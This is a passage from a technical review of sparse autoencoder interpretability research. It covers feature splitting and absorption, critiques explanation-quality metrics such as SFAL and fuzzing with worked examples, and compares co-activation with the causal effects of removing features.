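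Zhang and Wang tested whether the determiner features have similar effects by adding each feature's decoder direction to the model's activations at points where neither feature was active, in 18 prompts such as "The committee's primary". Both additions made the word "aim" more likely, raising the model's raw score for it by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61). They chose "aim" after an exploratory search, so the result shows that the directions can have similar effects, but not how general the similarity is.

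It is hard to say how common sharding is, where one concept is divided between features. Among pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions, compared with 80.0% of matched pairs with a cosine below 0.3. Two arbitrary features should be expected to fire separately, and similar directions make this less likely, so separate firing is weak evidence of a divided concept.

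Zhang and Wang therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol read the contexts of the separately firing pairs, without being told which had similar directions, and judge whether the two features were different kinds of the same thing. It answered yes in both of two passes for 15.8% of the pairs with similar directions and 3.3% of the control pairs. For more than half of the pairs in each group, it had too little evidence to judge. At least some of these features seem to divide a concept, but the audit doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how many.

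The audit also didn't require matching explanations. Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of 0.42 between decoder cosine and the similarity of explanations over many pairs. Features with similar directions often have similar explanations, but many don't. For example, a careful explainer should describe a feature for "the" differently from a feature for "whose".

### Distant directions, similar explanations

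The reverse case, in which features point in very different directions but get similar explanations, is easier to count. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measure it with the Feature Semantic Similarity Rate. They compute the decoder cosine and the cosine between explanation embeddings for every pair in a sample of features. Among the 10% of pairs with the lowest decoder cosine, the rate is the share whose explanation similarity is in the top 10% of all pairs.

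They applied it to 2,000 features from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, using the same family of SAEs as the coffee study. That gives about 2 million pairs, of which 200,000 count as distant:

| Source of the explanations | Feature Semantic Similarity Rate | Average similarity of explanations for distant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default | 15.92% | 0.475 |
| Claude, through Neuronpedia | 6.66% | 0.406 |
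| SAEExplainer | 3.74% | 0.383 |

If explanations had nothing to do with direction, the rate would be 10%. The default explanations do worse than that, so features pointing in very different directions were more likely than the average pair to get similar explanations. The examples suggest that the default explanations may be too general. Neuronpedia explained one feature as technical terms related to web development and design, and another as technical terms related to databases and software development. SAEExplainer described the first as HTML and CSS elements and the second as code for filling and migrating databases.

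All three rows use the same SAE. Replacing the default explanations with Claude's cut the rate by more than half, so the explainer caused most of these matches, not the SAE.

SAEExplainer's lead over Claude is less informative. He and colleagues trained SAEExplainer, a language model, to explain a feature from its decoder direction, whereas the other two explainers use text that activates the feature. This gives SAEExplainer an advantage, because the rate is based on comparing explanations with decoder directions. Its training also rewards explanations that another model can use to write text that strongly activates the feature. This discourages vague explanations, but He and colleagues noticed that pushing for the highest activations makes explanations narrower and loses some of the feature's broader meaning. A low rate could therefore come partly from explanations that are too specific.

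The measure also counts explanations as similar relative to other pairs, so they need not be nearly identical. Most feature directions are almost at right angles to each other, so the most distant tenth of pairs may be hardly more distant than the rest. The rate doesn't use activations, and it would miss the features for "they" and "he" or "she" however similar their explanations were, because their directions are too close.

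### Telling a broad explanation from a divided concept

The most direct check is to give an explainer excerpts that activate each feature and ask what distinguishes the two features. If each new explanation predicts its own feature's activations but not the other's, the shared explanation was too broad. For example, "third-person pronouns" would become "they" for one feature and "he or she" for the other. The explainer needs texts where one feature fires and the other doesn't, because the two features' top excerpts can look alike.

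A successful rewrite of the explanations doesn't rule out that the SAE has split one concept into several features, because the split may be easy to describe. Whether the split is a fault depends on where it falls. Singular and plural pronouns behave differently in a sentence, so separate features for them are reasonable. A colour feature that fires only near gendered language would be an accident of training, even if its explanation were perfect.

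Decoder directions give independent evidence. If two features with the same explanation have unrelated directions, they probably represent different things, and the explanation is more likely to be at fault. Similar directions suggest that one concept is split between the two features. Directions can't settle the question on their own, for the same reason that separate firing can't, but the two together are stronger evidence than either alone.

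Comparison with a smaller SAE on the same layer can test for division more directly. In the table of invented activations, Suvorikova and colleagues' activation similarity ρ between the undivided coffee feature and each of the split features is 0.71. For the absorption pair, it is 0.86 with the general feature and 0.51 with the espresso feature. In both cases the squares of the two similarities add up to 1, because the two features never fire together and between them account for all of the undivided feature's activity. A total well below 1 would mean that the pair misses some of that activity. The decoder directions distinguish splitting from absorption. The split features point the same way as the undivided one, with a cosine of 1, while the espresso feature's cosine with it is only 0.6.

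The weakness of this test is that a small SAE may also use one feature for two unrelated things because it has no room to separate them. If the larger SAE has a feature for each, their squares would also add up to 1. The broad feature's replacements can count as its parts only if the contexts show that it represents one concept.

The best evidence for absorption is a set of specific cases where the general feature should fire but doesn't. A researcher could run the general coffee feature on many mentions of each drink, list the mentions it misses, and look for another feature that fires on exactly those and has a decoder direction with a large coffee component. The coffee study did not do all of this. Some of the features that don't fire on "macchiato" may fail to because another feature has absorbed it, but the model may also represent the word poorly, or these features may depend on context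 that a list of single words doesn't supply.

The five features in layer 18 probably involve both kinds of fault. The drinks feature has a bad explanation, because "wine and coffee" does not fit "cup of poison", while "something that a person drinks" would. The other four could be parts of a divided coffee concept, as Ronge and colleagues suggest, but they overlap too much for clean splitting, and the study does not compare their decoder directions.

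## Scoring an explanation by comparing two neighbourhoods

Mercorio and colleagues judge a feature's explanation by whether meaning and behaviour agree. Their Semantic-Functional Alignment Score (SFAL) is high when the features closest to a given feature in meaning are also the ones that fire with it most reliably. SFAL takes little compute because no language model has to read excerpts. But meaning and behaviour can disagree even when an explanation is correct. A feature can fire alongside features whose explanations are nothing like its own, or share an explanation with features it never fires with. SFAL therefore relies on such exceptions being rare enough not to matter much.

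### How SFAL works

For each feature in an SAE, SFAL takes three steps:

1. An embedding model turns every explanation into a vector. The K features whose vectors have the highest cosine with the given feature's vector are its semantic neighbourhood.
2. The researchers run a corpus through the model and count, for every pair of features, the 256-token chunks in which both are active. The K features with the highest positive phi are the functional neighbourhood.
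3. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) measures how well the two neighbourhoods match.

NDCG comes from research on search engines, where Järvelin and Kekäläinen introduced it in 2002. A search engine returns a ranked list, and a relevant result is more useful near the top, where people look first. Discounted cumulative gain therefore adds up the relevance of the results, with less weight for lower ranks:

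DCG = Σ rel_r / log₂(r + 1)

Here rel_r is the relevance of the result at rank r, and the sum runs from rank 1 to rank K. The ideal value, IDCG, is the DCG of the best possible list. NDCG is DCG / IDCG, so it lies between 0 and 1.

To apply this to features, the natural choice is to treat the semantic neighbours as the search results and the functional neighbourhood as the standard of relevance. The paper doesn't state which list has which role. It also doesn't specify K or how relevance is graded. Relevance could be a plain yes or no, or it could depend on phi.

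### "Coffee" and "drink" with five neighbours

Suppose K is 5 and a semantic neighbour has a relevance of 1 if it is also a functional neighbour and 0 if it isn't. Both are assumptions for the sake of the example, and so are the neighbours in the table:

| Rank | Weight | Closest in meaning to "coffee" | Also fires with it? | Closest in meaning to "drink" | Also fires with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
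| 1 | 1.00 | tea | no | eating | no |
| 2 | 0.63 | espresso | yes | thirst | yes |
| 3 | 0.50 | cafés | yes | swallowing | no |
| 4 | 0.43 | hot chocolate | no | pouring | no |
| 5 | 0.39 | brewing | yes | chewing | no |

"Yes" means that the feature is among the five with the highest phi. The best possible list has five relevant features, so IDCG is the sum of all the weights, 2.95. "Coffee" scores (0.63 + 0.50 + 0.39) / 2.95, or 0.51. "Drink" scores 0.63 / 2.95, or 0.21, less than half as much, even though its explanation is correct. Its other functional neighbours are "coffee", "glass", "cup" and "water", which are all things rather than actions, and none of their explanations is among the five closest to its own.

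A score of 0.21 is still far above chance. If an explanation were unrelated to its feature, its semantic neighbours would be arbitrary, and the expected score in an SAE with 16,000 features would be about 0.0003. So in this version, even one shared neighbour is some evidence that an explanation is on the right subject. The difference between 0.21 and 0.51 may come only from the part of speech.

The details the paper leaves open can change the scores a good deal. Some implementations of NDCG calculate IDCG from the best ordering of the results returned. "Drink" would then score 0.63 and "coffee" 0.71, and a feature whose only relevant neighbour was at rank 1 would get a perfect 1. With K at 5 and yes-or-no relevance, at most 32 scores are possible, so a larger K would separate features more finely. But a larger K also brings in more distant neighbours, and a rare feature may not fire with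 that many others. Mercorio and colleagues list the fixed neighbourhood size as a limitation for this reason, and suggest adapting it to how sparse each feature is.

### The comparison with human raters

Mercorio and colleagues tested SFAL on SAEs for two open models, Gemma-2-9b (16,000 features per layer) and Llama-3.1-8b (32,000). They used layers 0, 8, 17, 25 and the last layer of each model, and counted how often features fired together in 50,000 documents from each SAE's training data.

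Four experts then rated 100 explanations, 20 from each layer, though it's unclear from the paper whether this was 100 per model or 100 in total. They read each explanation next to the texts that activated the feature most strongly, then rated it from 1 to 4 on soundness (how truthfully it describes the feature) and completeness (how many of the important activations it covers). The average of these ratings was the human score.

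The raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.64 for Gemma and 0.57 for Llama, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Mercorio and colleagues call this substantial, but by a common rule of thumb, even tentative conclusions need an alpha of at least 0.667. If all four experts rated every feature, their average score should have a reliability of roughly 0.85, so random disagreement between raters is not the main thing limiting the correlations. Averaging doesn't remove habits of judgment that a small group of raters may share, however.

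They compared the human scores with fuzzing scores and with six versions of SFAL that differ in their embedding model. The table shows fuzzing and three of the six:

| Automatic score | Gemma, Pearson | Gemma, Spearman | Llama, Pearson | Llama, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| SFAL, Qwen3 8B with search instruction | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| SFAL, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
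| SFAL, gte-Qwen2 7B | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Measured by Pearson correlation, all six versions of SFAL did better than fuzzing on Gemma. They did worse than fuzzing on Llama, though the best version came close.

SFAL's advantage over fuzzing on Gemma is smaller when measured by Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, than by Pearson correlation. The best version's lead drops from 0.19 to 0.07, and the gte-Qwen2 version falls behind fuzzing, with 0.50 against 0.56. The paper's claim that SFAL had a stronger correlation than fuzzing whichever embedding model it used is therefore true only of Pearson correlation. Mercorio and colleagues point out that fuzzing scores bunch together at the high end, and this can lower a Pearson correlation even when the scores put the features in a sensible order.

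With 100 features, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.53 to 0.76 for a correlation of 0.66 and about 0.30 to 0.61 for a correlation of 0.47, so the intervals overlap. A paired test could detect a smaller difference because both scores are for the same features, but the paper reports only whether each correlation differs from zero. If there were 50 features per model, the intervals would be wider.

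The fuzzing scores may not be equally good for the two models either. Mercorio and colleagues computed the Gemma scores with Gemini 2.0 Flash because Neuronpedia didn't have any, which implies that the Llama scores came from Neuronpedia. Their rating study was modelled on an earlier one, in which Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations against 700 excerpts. Fuzzing had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with those ratings, simulation 0.60, detection 0.59 and embedding scoring 0.32. The features and raters differ between the studies, so these correlations can't establish how SFAL ranks among the other scores, but they suggest that fuzzing can do better than it did on Gemma.

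Mercorio and colleagues also describe SFAL as more selective than fuzzing because its values are generally lower. However, the two scales have different baselines. Paulo and colleagues found that random explanations had a median fuzzing score of 0.51, while an arbitrary explanation should have an SFAL close to 0. A score of 0.5 is therefore about chance level for fuzzing but well above it for SFAL.

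SFAL may measure the feature rather than the explanation. A feature that responds to one clear thing is easy to explain and probably also fires with a coherent set of other features, while one with no clear pattern is likely to be hard to explain and to fire with a less coherent set. SFAL could then agree with human ratings across features even if it couldn't pick the better of two explanations for the same feature. Differences between layers could have a similar effect, since Paulo and colleagues found lower scores in the first few layers, and layer 0 supplied a fifth of the rated features.

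Researchers could test SFAL by giving each feature a good and a bad explanation and checking whether it scores the good one higher, or by shuffling the explanations within a layer and measuring how far the scores fall. The paper reports neither test. The raters also saw only the strongest activations, so SFAL's agreement with them isn't evidence that it can detect an explanation that fits those activations but fails on weaker ones.

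### Choosing the features by their SFAL score

Mercorio and colleagues chose the 100 features so that their SFAL scores covered the whole range. This was a reasonable way to show the raters explanations of varied quality, but it can raise SFAL's own correlation with the ratings, because correlations tend to be stronger when scores are more spread out. For example, height predicts success at basketball much better among all adults than among professional players, who are nearly all tall.

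The size of the effect depends on how much wider the chosen scores are spread than those of all features. Suppose the true correlation between SFAL and the ratings is r, the relation is linear, and the selection multiplies the standard deviation of SFAL by u. The correlation in the selected sample is then

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r is 0.50 and u is 1.5, r′ is 0.65. The same selection raises fuzzing's correlation with the ratings less, because it spreads out the fuzzing scores only to the extent that they correlate with SFAL. If fuzzing also had a true correlation of 0.50 with the ratings, and a correlation of 0.3 with SFAL, its correlation with the ratings in the selected sample would be 0.57, so two equally good scores would appear to differ by 0.08.

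This example shows that sampling alone could produce a gap like the 0.07 in Spearman correlation, but the figures of 1.5 and 0.3 are invented, so it doesn't establish that the Gemma result is an artefact. The same selection should have favoured SFAL on Llama, but SFAL still didn't beat fuzzing there, so a fair comparison on Llama may be worse for SFAL than the table suggests.

It is not unusual to select features using the score being tested. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that writes interpretations of what triggers a feature, what the feature does to the output and what function connects the two. The paper checked its functional score on 40 features chosen to include low, middle and high values. Two researchers rated the features, and their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.865. The score's pass or fail results matched each researcher's on more than 92% of the features,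 but that rate could be different for features picked at random. A random sample would avoid the problem, as would weighting each rated feature by how many features it represents.

### Scores that depend on other explanations

SFAL compares explanations with one another, so each feature's score depends on the whole dictionary. Changing one feature's explanation has no effect on another's fuzzing score, because fuzzing tests each explanation against text. Suppose the explainer mislabels the espresso feature as "Italian surnames". Espresso then drops out of the semantic neighbourhood of "coffee", the cafés, hot chocolate and brewing features each move up one rank, and a feature that doesn't fire with "coffee" takes fifth place. The score of "coffee" falls from 0.51 to 0.36, although the feature and its explanation haven't changed.

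Errors in other explanations can also raise a score. If an explainer describes every feature active on recipe pages as "terms related to food", these features will be close in meaning and will also fire in the same chunks. They will all score well, even though the explanations are useless for telling them apart. SFAL counts co-firing over 256 tokens, which mostly captures topic, so it tends to give higher scores to explanations that name the topic than to those that name the exact word.

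SFAL can also miss a clearly wrong explanation if it is close in meaning to the correct one. If someone swapped the explanations of the coffee and tea features, the feature that fires on coffee would be labelled "tea". Its nearest explanations would still include espresso, cafés and brewing, so its score would hardly change. A fuzzing test would probably expose the error, since the highlighted word would be "coffee" and the explanation would mention only tea.

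Correct explanations can score badly too. Mercorio and colleagues concede that their assumption fails for a verb and its object. It also fails for features that the SAE has split by context. For example, a coffee feature for recipes and another for café reviews would be each other's closest neighbours in meaning but would seldom activate in the same chunk.

Scores for rare features can also be unreliable. Balcells and colleagues point out that similarities are reliable only when features fire together enough times. A feature active in only three or four chunks will have its highest phi with other rare features that happened to be active in the same chunks. Its functional neighbourhood will then be partly accidental, and even a perfect explanation can't predict it.

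Mercorio and colleagues also call co-occurrence an imperfect proxy for a real functional link between features and recommend using SFAL to complement causal methods.

### Cost and use for flagging

All of the paper's SFAL experiments took two hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU. Renting one for that long probably costs less than ten dollars. The fuzzing scores for Gemma cost about $100 in Gemini fees. If that covered every feature in the five layers, each one cost about a tenth of a cent, so SFAL saves money on something that was already fairly cheap. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, the detection scoring and open models used by Paulo and colleagues had already made scoring about 150 times cheaper than the original simulation method.

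SFAL also needs an explanation for every feature in the dictionary before it can score any of them. Anyone who only wants to know the average quality of an SAE's explanations can instead fuzz a random sample of features. Fuzzing 500 features with Llama 70B as the scorer would cost about $3.40, by Paulo and colleagues' estimates. SFAL saves the most when someone wants a score for every feature and the explanations already exist, as they do for many SAEs on Neuronpedia.

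SFAL's cost advantage is less certain for very large SAEs. The cost of scoring with a language model grows in proportion to the number of features, while the number of pairs SFAL compares grows with the square of that number. Going from 16,000 features to a million multiplies the features by about 60 and the pairs by about 4,000. Mercorio and colleagues expect SFAL to remain far cheaper at that scale, but the largest SAEs they tested had 32,000 features.

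Their estimate of the counting work also looks too low. They assume that 20 to 50 features are typically active in a chunk, and the number of updates to the co-firing table grows with the square of that number. But Paulo and colleagues report averages of 34 to 52 active features per token for SAEs of the same kind and size at the same five Gemma layers, so a chunk of 256 varied tokens must activate many more. The measured two hours already include this work, so the error affects only the forecast for larger SAEs.

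SFAL takes few resources to compute, so it is attractive as a first filter for choosing which explanations to examine more closely. Suppose its correlation with human ratings is 0.66 and both scores follow a normal distribution. If a researcher flags the fifth of features with the lowest SFAL, about 54% of them will also be in the lowest-rated fifth, compared with 20% for a random selection. If the correlation is 0.5, which is possible given the sampling, the figure is 44%. This filter is useful, but it misses about half of the worst explanations and flags many that are fine. The flagged features should therefore go through a further test, such as fuzzing or detection, and a low SFAL alone is not enough reason to rewrite an explanation.

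Some filters need even less computation. *Aligned Training* (2026) scores each feature using only the SAE's weights, by taking the dot product of the feature's encoder and decoder directions (w_i · d_i). The paper suggests that features scoring near or below zero are uninterpretable products of training. The score requires no text, explanations or embedding model, and has a Pearson correlation of 0.32 with automatic measures of interpretability. This correlation can't be compared directly with SFAL's, which was measured against human ratings. Because the score doesn't take the explanation into account, it can flag bad features but can't identify a bad explanation of a good feature.

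### Would comparing co-firing profiles help?

The verb-object problem arises because phi is high for words that appear together, while embedding similarity is high for words with similar meanings. Ranking functional neighbours by the similarity of their co-firing profiles could fix this. *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) describes a similar technique for words, based on second-order co-occurrence, which can link words that don't appear in the same context.

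*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) defines a profile that would suit this comparison, though the paper uses it for something else. The profile lists how often each other feature fires when a given feature does, with the values divided by their total so that they sum to 1. Two features could count as functional neighbours if the cosine between their profiles is high. The comparison should leave out the entries for the two features themselves, because otherwise "drink" and "coffee" would look different partly because each feature always fires with itself.

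In the invented counts used earlier, the profile of "tea" is much closer to that of "coffee" than the profile of "drink" is. "Drink" might likewise gain "eating", "swallowing" and "pouring" as functional neighbours and lose "thirst". Ranks 1, 3 and 4 of its semantic list would then be relevant, and its score would rise from 0.21 to 0.65 without any change to its explanation. We can also use profiles to compare two features that never fire together, as long as each fires with enough other features.

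This is a suggestion, and the gain in the example depends on neighbours chosen to illustrate it. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues come nearest to testing the suggestion, since they compare features using graphs of the tokens near each feature's activations. These graphs don't record which other features fire with it, and they compare the resulting clusters with decoder directions, so they don't test the verb-object case.

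This would probably be only a partial fix. Profiles counted over 256-token chunks would probably reflect mostly topic, so "coffee" and "drink" would have similar profiles too. Features that the SAE has split by context would still have different profiles, because a coffee feature for recipes and one for café reviews fire alongside different things. An explanation that names only the topic could also still score well.

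The simplest test would be to compute SFAL both ways for features that people have already rated and see whether the profile version agrees better with the ratings, particularly for verbs and their objects. Mercorio and colleagues published their code, processed data and scores, so most of the material for this test exists. The test should also include shuffled explanations, because a version of SFAL that raised the scores of correct and incorrect explanations alike would be no improvement.

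## Firing together and having the same effect

SFAL, like much of the work on joint firing, assumes that features that fire together have related effects on what the model does. Researchers can test this by removing a feature, running the rest of the model and measuring what changes. The results so far suggest that joint firing only weakly predicts shared effects, partly because many features don't have one fixed effect.

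### Joint firing as an upper limit

Suvorikova and colleagues worked out how joint firing limits shared effects when the rest of the model behaves simply. Let F stand for everything after the SAE's layer, so that F(x) lists the model's scores for each possible next token. Removing feature i from the activation vector x changes these scores by

e_i(x) = F(x − f_i(x) d_i) − F(x)

The causal similarity of two features is the cosine between their changes, taken over all tokens:

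causal similarity = E[e_i · e_j] / √(E[‖e_i‖²] E[‖e_j‖²])

It is 1 if removing either feature always changes the scores in the same proportions, 0 if the changes are unrelated on average, and negative if they tend to go in opposite directions.

To connect this with joint firing, they use the Jacobian J, a table of rates. Each entry gives how much one output score changes when one entry of x increases slightly. The Jacobian is constant if these rates are the same for every x. In that case, and to first order, removing feature i changes the scores by −f_i(x) J d_i. The change always lies along J d_i, and only its size depends on the token. Substituting this into the definition gives Proposition 2:

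causal similarity ≈ ρ × cos(J d_i, J d_j)

Here ρ is the uncentred co-activation defined earlier, and the second factor is the cosine between the two directions' effects on the output. A cosine is at most 1, so causal similarity can't exceed ρ, but it can be far below ρ or even negative. Suvorikova and colleagues state the result for features from two SAEs at the same place in the model, but the algebra is the same for two features of one SAE.

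An invented example shows how far below the limit two features can fall. Suppose an SAE has two coffee features, the activation vector has only two entries, and we follow the scores of two possible next words, "beans" and "shop". Each unit added to the first entry raises both scores by 0.52. Each unit added to the second raises the score for "beans" by 1.79 and lowers the score for "shop" by the same amount.

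| | First coffee feature | Second coffee feature |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on four tokens | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 3, 4, 1 |
| Decoder direction | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.96, −0.28) |
| Effect on "beans" per unit of activation | 1 | 0 |
| Effect on "shop" per unit of activation | 0 | 1 |

The features fire on the same tokens, with a ρ of 29/30, or 0.97. Their decoder cosine is 0.84, high enough for Zhang and Wang to count them as redundant. Both explanations would probably be "coffee". But their causal similarity is 0.97 × 0 = 0, because removing the first lowers only "beans" and removing the second lowers only "shop". The directions differ mainly in their second entry, and the later layers respond much more strongly to that entry than to the first.

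Conversely, two perpendicular directions can have the same effect if J maps both to the same change in the scores. Their causal similarity then equals ρ.

The ρ in this formula is computed over tokens, so the phi of 0.51 between the "drink" and "coffee" features over passages doesn't affect it. The two features never fire on the same token, so their causal similarity is 0 even if both make "cup" more likely. A causal similarity of 0 can therefore mean that two features have unrelated effects or that they never fire on the same token. Researchers can distinguish these cases by reporting the two factors separately.

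In a real model the Jacobian changes with the input, and the limit on causal similarity is looser. Suvorikova and colleagues replace ρ with a version that gives more weight to tokens on which the features affect the output more strongly. Suppose two features each fire on 100 tokens with an activation of 1, and share only one of them. Their ρ is 0.01. If the output is ten times as sensitive to both features on the shared token as on the others, the weighted version is 100/199, or about 0.5. So two features that rarely fire together could have a causal similarity of up to about 0.5. To first order, only features that never fire on the same token are sure to have a causal similarity of 0.

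### Removing a feature and watching the next layer

Balcells and colleagues linked features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small by how they fire, then tested a different causal claim, that removing the earlier feature changes the later one.

They set the earlier feature to zero and rebuilt the activation vector, then added back the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so that the removal was the only change. They then ran the next layer and recorded the absolute change in the later feature's activation. For each similarity measure, they divided the scale into ten ranges and drew ten random feature pairs from each range for each of the 11 layer pairs, or about 1,100 feature pairs per measure.

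The average causal effect rose with similarity for all four measures (Pearson correlation, Jaccard, necessity and sufficiency). Balcells and colleagues conclude that the measures are at least weak indicators of that effect. They describe the link as weak for Pearson correlation, and it was weakest for Jaccard. They present the results as box plots without a coefficient, so we can't say exactly how strong the links are.

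The test itself may make the link look weaker than it is. Balcells and colleagues removed one feature at a time, and they point out that a feature would seem to have no effect if a redundant one still made the later feature fire. Differences in scale may also weaken the measured link, because maximum activations vary widely between features and the procedure they describe doesn't rescale the later feature's activation. The same proportional change would therefore look large for one feature and small for another.

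The strongest correlations are the least informative about computation, because many pairs above 0.95 are probably the same direction carried from one layer to the next. Removing the earlier copy should reduce the later one almost automatically.

### One feature removed in many contexts

If the Jacobian were constant, removing a given feature would always push the output scores in the same direction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) developed a method that in effect checks this, called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They used three SAEs of different designs, each with about 65,000 features, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

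For each context in which a feature was active, they rebuilt the activation vector with and without the feature and ran both versions through the rest of the model. The differences between the two sets of output scores, from up to 64 contexts, form a cloud of points for each feature. They scaled every point to the same length and averaged the cosine between pairs of points. A high average means that removing the feature has a consistent effect. When the average was low, they checked whether the points lay along one line in opposite directions, formed a few separate bundles or varied within at most eight dimensions.

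They compared two groups of features, using an analogy with values and pointers in programming. A value-like feature carries fixed information, such as the country a city is in. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains. One pointer task is to copy the word that followed the same random words earlier in the prompt, so the right answer is different in almost every prompt.

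The counts below combine the three SAEs and leave out features with fewer than eight usable contexts. A pointer-like feature counts once for each task it was selected for.

| Effect of removing the feature | Value-like | Pointer-like |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Variation within a few dimensions | 2,032 (19.1%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Opposite directions or separate bundles | 26 (0.2%) | 0 |
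| Diffuse | 2,589 (24.4%) | 74 (31.0%) |
| No pattern that met the criteria | 5,960 (56.1%) | 159 (66.5%) |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

Only 28 of 10,871 cases had one consistent direction. The number depends on the thresholds, but a constant Jacobian clearly describes this model poorly over such varied prompts. The simple product in Proposition 2 therefore helps show why firing together isn't enough to give two features the same effect, but it is less useful for predicting how similar their effects will be.

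The effects of removing a feature varied within a few dimensions for 14% of value-like features in the ReLU SAE and for 30% and 36% in the other two, compared with about 1% of pointer-like features. Removal had a single consistent effect about equally often in both groups. Hoang and colleagues attribute the difference to what each kind of feature has to do. For example, a feature that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise different scores each time, although it serves the same function in both.

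The label "value-like" is loose, however. The selection procedure was meant to find a small set of features that control a city's country, but in the ReLU SAE it picked 12,900, a fifth of the dictionary. Many of them may have little to do with countries, which could help explain why more than half fit no pattern. The two groups also came from different selection procedures and different prompts, so differences between them may not be due only to the kind of feature.

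A diffuse effect can still be important. For a task in which the prompt assigns labels to pairs of words, Hoang and colleagues found nine features in one SAE that were each active in at least 90% of examples. Removing all nine reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features of similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. Because each of the nine is active in at least 90% of examples, any two are active together in at least 80%. But removing them as a group doesn't establish that they have the same effect, since each could supply a different part of the operation.

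### Work that activating texts don't show

A feature can affect steps in the model's computation before the output scores. Liu and Deng looked for features that steer attention in the next layer. An attention head compares a query at one position with keys at that position and each earlier one. The query represents what information is relevant to its position, and each key represents what information is available at its own. A feature's decoder direction can change the query or a key.

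They computed how well each feature's direction, acting as a query, matches every other feature's direction acting as a key:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

Here q_i and k_j are the two decoder directions after the head's query and key weights have transformed them, and d is the number of dimensions the head uses. A softmax then turns each row of scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. Liu and Deng call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention goes to ten features. They call a feature a key hub if the ten features that attend to it most give it, on average, more than 25% of their attention.

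In this simulation, features interact one at a time, but a real position has dozens of active features. Liu and Deng therefore removed some of the specialists from real prompts. They paired each with an ordinary feature of similar decoder length that was active on the same token. In 93 to 100% of pairs, removing the query specialist changed attention from that position more than removing the ordinary feature did. The median ratio between the two changes ranged from 43 to 2,161 across the sets they tested. Removing the key hub had the larger effect in 88 to 98% of pairs, with median ratios of 9 to 37.

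The two features in each pair fire on the same token, but one has a far larger effect on attention than the other. An earlier test on output scores used the same kind of pairing. Removing the features aligned with output words changed the relevant score by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for their partners. Sharing one token doesn't mean that two features regularly fire together, but these results show that firing on the same token implies little about having the same effect.

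Attention also lets features work together without firing on the same token. A feature active on "drinks" could act as a key, and a feature active on "coffee", two or three tokens later, could act as the query that matches it. If the model worked this way, the two features would be parts of one computation, but their co-activation by token and their causal similarity would both be 0. Counting co-activation by passage would detect the pair, but couldn't distinguish it from two features that merely share a topic.

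The kind of effect to look for depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, hardly any early-layer features have a decoder direction that points to a coherent group of output words, but over half of final-layer features do. Many early features are aligned with input words. An explanation of what such a feature makes the model write would probably be wrong or empty, even if the feature is essential to later layers.

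Liu and Deng tested each feature on the prompt that activates it most strongly. Their tests show that the features have these effects, but not that they have the same effects on other prompts. Hoang and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that they do.

### What a feature responds to and what it promotes

A feature's explanation could describe both the text that activates the feature and the words the feature makes more likely. The agent in *From Input to Output* writes a separate description of each, then a third that connects them. It tests the first description on new prompts, including some that resemble activating text but should not activate the feature. It tests the second by strengthening the feature in prompts that activate it and listing the output tokens whose scores rise or fall. If a description fails its test, the agent can revise it or collect more evidence, for up to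 ten rounds.

Of 250 features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B, 215 ended with descriptions that passed at both ends. A language model, with review by the researchers, then sorted them by how the two ends are related:

| Relation | Share of features | Responds to | Makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent: the same core concept | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Shift: different but connected concepts | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai" |
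| Break: no connection established | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

For about 70% of these features, an accurate description of the activating text doesn't describe what the feature promotes. We should expect this from a model that predicts the next word, since the word after "coffee" is seldom "coffee". In many cases, the activating text and what the feature promotes involve different things that go together, such as trucks and freight. A similar association makes the "drink" and "coffee" features fire in the same passages, but here it connects the text that activates a single feature with what that feature promotes.

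The exact shares depend on where the line between Equivalent and Shift falls. The paper counts a feature for legal citations that promotes "Code" and "statutes" as a Shift, although this seems no less equivalent than construction materials and mortar. Two researchers independently labelled 40 of the features and agreed on 70% of the relations.

Breaks may also be more common than 7%, because two steps in the method favour finding a link. The agent revises until a judge accepts a connection between the two ends or the rounds run out, and the model that assigns the relation is given the proposed connection. The paper classifies a feature that responds to "alone" and promotes "horrible" and "disgusting", for example, as a Shift from isolation to negative feeling, but another reader might call it a Break.

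### Do better explanations go with better steering?

Researchers often steer a model by adding a feature's decoder direction to the activations while the model writes. If explanations described effects well, SAEs with better explanations should be better for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 90 SAEs, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity.

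To measure interpretability, they had a language model explain 1,000 features per SAE and predict which new texts would activate them. To measure steering, they strengthened 100 of those features, one at a time, while the model under study answered ordinary instructions. A language-model judge rated each answer on whether it contained the feature's concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

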